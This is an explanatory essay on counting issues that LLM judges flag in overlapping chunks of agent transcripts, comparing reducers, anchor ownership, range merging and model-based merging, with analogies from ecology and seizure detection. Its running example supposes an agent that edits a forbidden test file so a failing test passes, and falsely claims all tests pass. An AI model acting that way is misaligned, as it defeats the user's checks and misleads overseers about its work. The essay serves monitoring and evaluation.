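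If the overlap is at most half the chunk length, no passage goes to more than two judges. Two judges read a share (K − 1)o / N of the text, which approaches o / (w − o) for long transcripts. In the date-parsing run it is 10%, slightly below the limit of 11.1%, because the first and last chunks each have only one neighbour.

Suppose a set of such transcripts contains 100 issues at random positions, and a judge can recognise each from a single message but catches only 60% of those it reads. Without overlap, it reports 60 issues on average. With overlap, it reads ten of the issues twice and produces 66 findings on average. If the two readings are independent, it has an 84% chance of catching each of those ten at least once, so the 66 findings cover an average of 62.4 different issues. Overlap therefore raises the number of findings by 10% but the number of different issues found by only 4%.

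The true gain is probably smaller, because the same model does both readings. Mohammadi notes that if every sample from a judge misses a fault, voting among them cannot recover it. The surrounding text differs between overlapping chunks, so the readings may be less alike than repeated samples of the same input.

An issue that spans several messages is less likely to appear whole in both chunks. For a 1,500-token issue, the probability is (2,000 − 1,500) / 18,000, or 2.8%. But a judge may report an issue after seeing only part of it, so duplicates can occur even without overlap. For example, one judge might flag a dangerous command, and the next might flag its output.

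Nobody appears to have measured how often judges report the same issue in two overlapping chunks. Wildlife surveys have the same problem with overlapping photographs. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) for Surveying Marine Fauna*, successive images of dugongs overlapped by 10%, and an observer identified the animals that appeared twice and subtracted the duplicates from the count. *New technologies in the mix* cites research on automated surveys in which programs that detected 80% of the animals also produced 3 to 20 false or duplicate detections for every true one. That figure doesn't separate false detections from duplicates, so it can't be used as an estimate for judges.

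### Which reducers count repeats

The release notes from Meridian Labs list no overlap option for Inspect Scout up to 6 May 2026, so an evaluator who wants overlapping chunks has to supply the lists of messages. Scout's built-in reducers differ in how they would treat an issue that two judges report:

| Reducer | What it returns | Effect of the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| any | "Yes" if any chunk gave "yes" | None |
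| max, min | The highest or lowest score | None |
| union | All the different values in the chunks' lists | None if the values are identical |
| mean | The average score | The issue affects two scores |
| median, mode, majority | The middle or most common value | The issue gets two votes |
| last | The value from the last chunk | None, unless the last chunk contains the repeat |
| llm | A model's synthesis of all the answers | Depends on the model and prompt |

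Counting an issue twice because it falls in an overlap can change the mean score a lot. If one of ten chunks scores 80 for deception and the others score 0, the mean is 8. If the deceptive passage is in an overlap, two of eleven chunks score 80 and the mean is 14.5 for the same behavior. In a majority vote, the extra chunk could turn a 5–5 tie into 6–5.

Each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm, even if the reducer ignores exact repeats. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean chunks, independently, the "any" reducer wrongly flags 18.3% of clean transcripts split into ten chunks and 19.9% of those split into eleven. Overlapping the original ten chunks by half a chunk turns them into 19, which raises the rate to 31.9%.

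Adding counts from overlapping chunks can count the same error twice. In one example from Meridian Labs' documentation, the judge reports how many tool errors the agent encountered. If one chunk gives 4 and the next gives 3, a custom reducer that adds them gets 7, even if two of the errors are in the overlap. A reducer can't correct the total from the counts alone, because they don't show which errors the chunks share.

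The judge should therefore return a list of findings. Scout can request a list in which each finding has a category and an explanation that cites message numbers. It then converts a citation such as [M49] into a reference that contains the original message's identifier. An evaluator should compare these identifiers rather than the message numbers, because Meridian Labs doesn't specify whether a message repeated in the next chunk keeps its number.

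Scout also doesn't combine results from different agents' spans. If a sub-agent gives a false report, the judges of the sub-agent's span and the main agent's span may both flag it, and the evaluator then has to remove the duplicate.

### Giving each message to one chunk

Suppose the agent in the date-parsing run edits a test file in message 49, although the user has forbidden it. The edit and its result in message 50 occupy tokens 36,501 to 38,000. With 20,000-token chunks and a 2,000-token overlap, chunk 2 ends at token 38,000 and chunk 3 starts at token 36,001, so both contain the edit. Both judges have a copy of the ban, and each reports one finding:

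| Chunk | Anchor | Type | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | M49 | Forbidden edit | The agent edited a test file against the user's instructions |
| 3 | M49 | Forbidden edit | The agent changed an expected date to make a failing test pass |

The simplest way to count an issue once is to assign each message to one chunk and ignore findings about that message from any other chunk. The judge still sees the repeated text, but only as context.

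Older question-answering software assigns text this way. GluonNLP, a language-processing library, includes a function for documents that a model reads through a sliding window. If a word appears in two windows, the program uses the score from the window with "maximum context", the one where the shorter of the word's left and right contexts is longer. The edit starts 1,500 tokens before the end of chunk 2 but only 500 tokens after the start of chunk 3, so the evaluator assigns it to chunk 2 and discards the finding from chunk 3.

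This rule in effect splits each overlap down the middle. For transcripts, it may be better to assign the whole overlap to the earlier chunk. A judge usually needs earlier messages to check a claim, and the earlier chunk has at least 18,000 tokens before the overlap. The next chunk then has all 2,000 repeated tokens as background for the first message assigned to it. But the last message assigned to a chunk may have nothing after it, so the judge can't see whether the agent corrected a mistake.

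The judge in *TRIAGE* (2026) labels the role of one action at a time in an agent's run, and sees up to five action-result pairs before that action and five after. The researchers kept the input this short because long inputs were expensive and made the judge focus less on the action. But with one call per action, the date-parsing run would need about 130 calls, and most of the text would go to the judge 11 times.

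Telling the judge not to report issues in the repeated text may not be enough. In *SimplePro* (2026), a model that comments on video kept repeating its previous answer, even though it was told not to and could see its earlier answers. Filtering out the repeats with a program raised the average F1 score on one benchmark from 29.81 to 35.23 and left accuracy on another unchanged at 54.8%. For transcripts, a program should likewise check each finding's anchor and remove findings that belong to another chunk.

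Ownership fails when the judge of the owning chunk misses the issue. If the forbidden edit belongs to chunk 2 and only the judge of chunk 3 reports it, the program discards a correct finding. Ownership can also fail when judges could cite different messages for the same issue. Suppose the edit is message 49, which belongs to chunk 2, and its result is message 50, which belongs to chunk 3. If the judge of chunk 2 cites the result and the judge of chunk 3 cites the edit, the program discards both findings because each cites a message that belongs to the other chunk.

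*Deep Mangoes* (2019) uses a related rule to count fruit in photographs. It divides each photograph into tiles in several different ways and ignores only the detections that touch a tile's edge, because another tile should show that mango whole. A transcript program could similarly drop a finding of "unsupported claim" in the first repeated message, since the previous chunk contains what came before. This works only if the evidence is shorter than the overlap.

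### Merging by message and type

An evaluator can instead keep all the findings and merge those with the same anchor and type. Both findings about the test file have the key (message 49, forbidden edit), so they become one. If only one judge reports the edit, the evaluator keeps that finding and so benefits from the second reading.

The program only needs to compare two findings if they come from neighbouring chunks and both have anchors in the overlap. *Scalable Detection of Fossil Palynomorphs in Multifocal Digital Microscopy Images* (2026) similarly compares detections of microscopic fossils only between overlapping tiles. If eleven judges report five issues each, comparing every pair of the 55 findings would take 1,485 comparisons. This restriction reduces that to ten if each judge has one finding in each of its overlaps.

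This method can merge two different issues in the same message. If message 43 falsely claims that all tests pass and that the documentation is up to date, each claim is a "false claim" in message 43. The program can reduce this problem by never merging findings from the same chunk. For each key, it keeps the largest number of findings that any one chunk reported. The count is then two if both judges report both claims, but it is one if each judge reports only a different claim, so the program misses an issue.

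It can also fail to merge reports of one issue when the judges describe it differently. The judge of chunk 3 might label the edit "cheating" rather than "forbidden edit", or cite message 50. A fixed list of types helps, but more than one type may apply. *Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) merges duplicate records extracted from documents in two stages. It first merges records with identical keys, then groups the rest by embedding similarity. Applied to judges' findings, the second stage could merge differently worded descriptions of the same edit, but it could also merge descriptions of two similar edits.

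### Merging spans that overlap

If the judge cites a range of messages instead of a single one, the program can merge two findings when their ranges overlap enough. The usual measure in image analysis is intersection over union,

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which divides what two ranges share by everything they cover together. For example, *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025) divides photographs into tiles that overlap by 60% and merges detections of insects if their IoU is at least 50%.

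Suppose the judge of chunk 2 cites messages 49 and 50 for the forbidden edit, because its chunk ends there. The judge of chunk 3 cites messages 49 to 53, which include a later test run and the agent's comment on it. The ranges share two of five messages, so their IoU is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the two findings stay separate and the edit is counted twice. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (2026) illustrates the same failure with an object that straddles two image tiles. The fragment in one tile and the complete object in the next have an IoU of 0.41, so the program counts one correct detection and one false detection.

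Dividing the overlap by the length of the shorter range would solve this case, because chunk 3's range contains chunk 2's. But it would also merge the forbidden edit with a finding that the agent made no progress between messages 45 and 90.

The amount of overlap required for a match can change the results a great deal. In *MCLF*, a program detected epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. If any overlap between a predicted and a real seizure counted as a match, the program found 100% of the real seizures. It found 99.05% if the overlap had to last at least 15 seconds, 93.81% at 30 seconds and 56.37% at 60 seconds. An evaluator who merges ranges faces the same choice, although these figures come from matching predictions to real events rather than to each other.

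Seizure researchers also have rules for what counts as one event. *SzCORE* (2024), a framework for testing seizure detectors, recommends merging events less than 90 seconds apart and splitting very long ones. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) follows this framework, sets the maximum length at 300 seconds, and doesn't count extra predictions near one real seizure as false positives. Before counting issues in a transcript, an evaluator similarly has to decide whether an agent rerunning a failing command 20 times is one issue or 20.

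Scoring also needs a rule for long findings that cover several issues. If a judge reports that the agent misled the user between messages 40 and 90, and human annotators marked three separate false claims there, the judge could get credit for one or three. *EEGAgentBench* allows one prediction to detect several real events. The time-aligned scoring in *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) is stricter and counts all but the first event covered by a long prediction as missed.

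### Asking a model to merge

A language model can recognise that two differently worded findings describe the same edit, even if the judges gave different types or ranges. Scout's "llm" reducer sends a model the answer, value and explanation from each chunk. The documentation includes a sample prompt for security findings, with instructions to put the most severe issues first, "deduplicate overlapping findings", and write a concise summary.

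This prompt produces a readable summary but isn't suitable for counting issues. A model that has to be concise may leave out minor issues along with the duplicates, and the prompt doesn't define a duplicate. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which looks for faults in agent benchmarks, uses a clearer test. Its model treats two descriptions as the same problem if fixing one would also fix the other. Restoring the test file would resolve both findings about message 49, so they are duplicates.

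The same test can merge too many findings when the evaluator wants to count occurrences. If the agent changed two expected dates in separate messages because it misunderstood a time zone, correcting the misunderstanding might fix both. The model would then report one problem, although the agent broke the user's rule twice. The prompt should also have the model check whether both findings refer to the same action at the same point in the run.

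Models can also leave duplicates unmerged. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had a panel of models compare pairs of answers and found that the models tended to call a difference material when only the wording had changed. People then reviewed every pair that a majority of the panel had flagged. An evaluator could likewise have people check a sample of merged and unmerged pairs.

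Both findings also have to be in the model's context at once. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a program divided very long patient notes into five chunks that overlapped by 1,000 tokens. GPT-4 received each chunk in turn, with an instruction to remove duplicated information, and the program then joined the five outputs. If the other chunks weren't in its context, GPT-4 couldn't remove the text that the overlap had duplicated.

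### When the two readings disagree

None of these methods specifies whether to count an issue in the overlap that only one judge reports. Suppose again that a judge catches 60% of issues at each reading, independently. Counting an issue if either judge reports it catches 84% of the issues in the overlap, but makes false alarms almost twice as likely there as elsewhere. Requiring both judges to report it catches only 36%, so issues are more likely to be missed in the overlap than in the rest of the transcript.

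The two judges may also reach opposite conclusions about the edit, for example because the user's permission to edit the file is in chunk 2 but not in chunk 3. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from chunks of about 30,000 characters, with an overlap of 2,000. If a later chunk gives a different answer, the system keeps both and records which passage each came from. An evaluator could also keep both findings, then give another judge a new chunk with the edit in the middle, from about token 27,000 to 47,000. Keeping only the first or most severe finding would hide the disagreement.

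If the judge scores every message, the program can combine the scores from overlapping chunks before it counts issues. *Cross-Modality Transfer Learning from PSG to FMCW Radar for Event-Level Apnea–Hypopnea Segmentation* does this for breathing interruptions during sleep. It averages the predictions from overlapping windows at each point in time, applies a threshold, and merges events separated by short gaps. Suppose the judge gives message 49 a score of 0.3 for a rule violation in chunk 2 and 0.9 in chunk 3. The average is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the message once.

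*When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* instead gives less weight to predictions near the border of a tile. Its weights follow a smooth curve across the overlap and always add up to 1. Message 49 starts a quarter of the way into the overlap, so chunk 2 would get about 85% of the weight and chunk 3 about 15%. The combined score would be 0.39, below the threshold. This method gives more weight to the judge with more context on both sides, and in this example that judge would have seen the user's permission. If the judge of chunk 2 had missed a real violation, the same weights would leave it unflagged.

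Disagreements can also help an evaluator estimate how many issues both judges missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If the judges of the earlier chunks report n₁ issues in the overlaps, the judges of the later chunks report n₂, and m issues appear in both sets, the estimated total is n₁n₂ / m. For example, if the first set contains 12 real issues over many transcripts, the second contains 10, and 8 appear in both, the judges have found 14 different issues. The estimate is 15, which suggests that they missed one. This method assumes that the two readings are independent. If both judges tend to overlook the same kinds of issue, the true number is higher.
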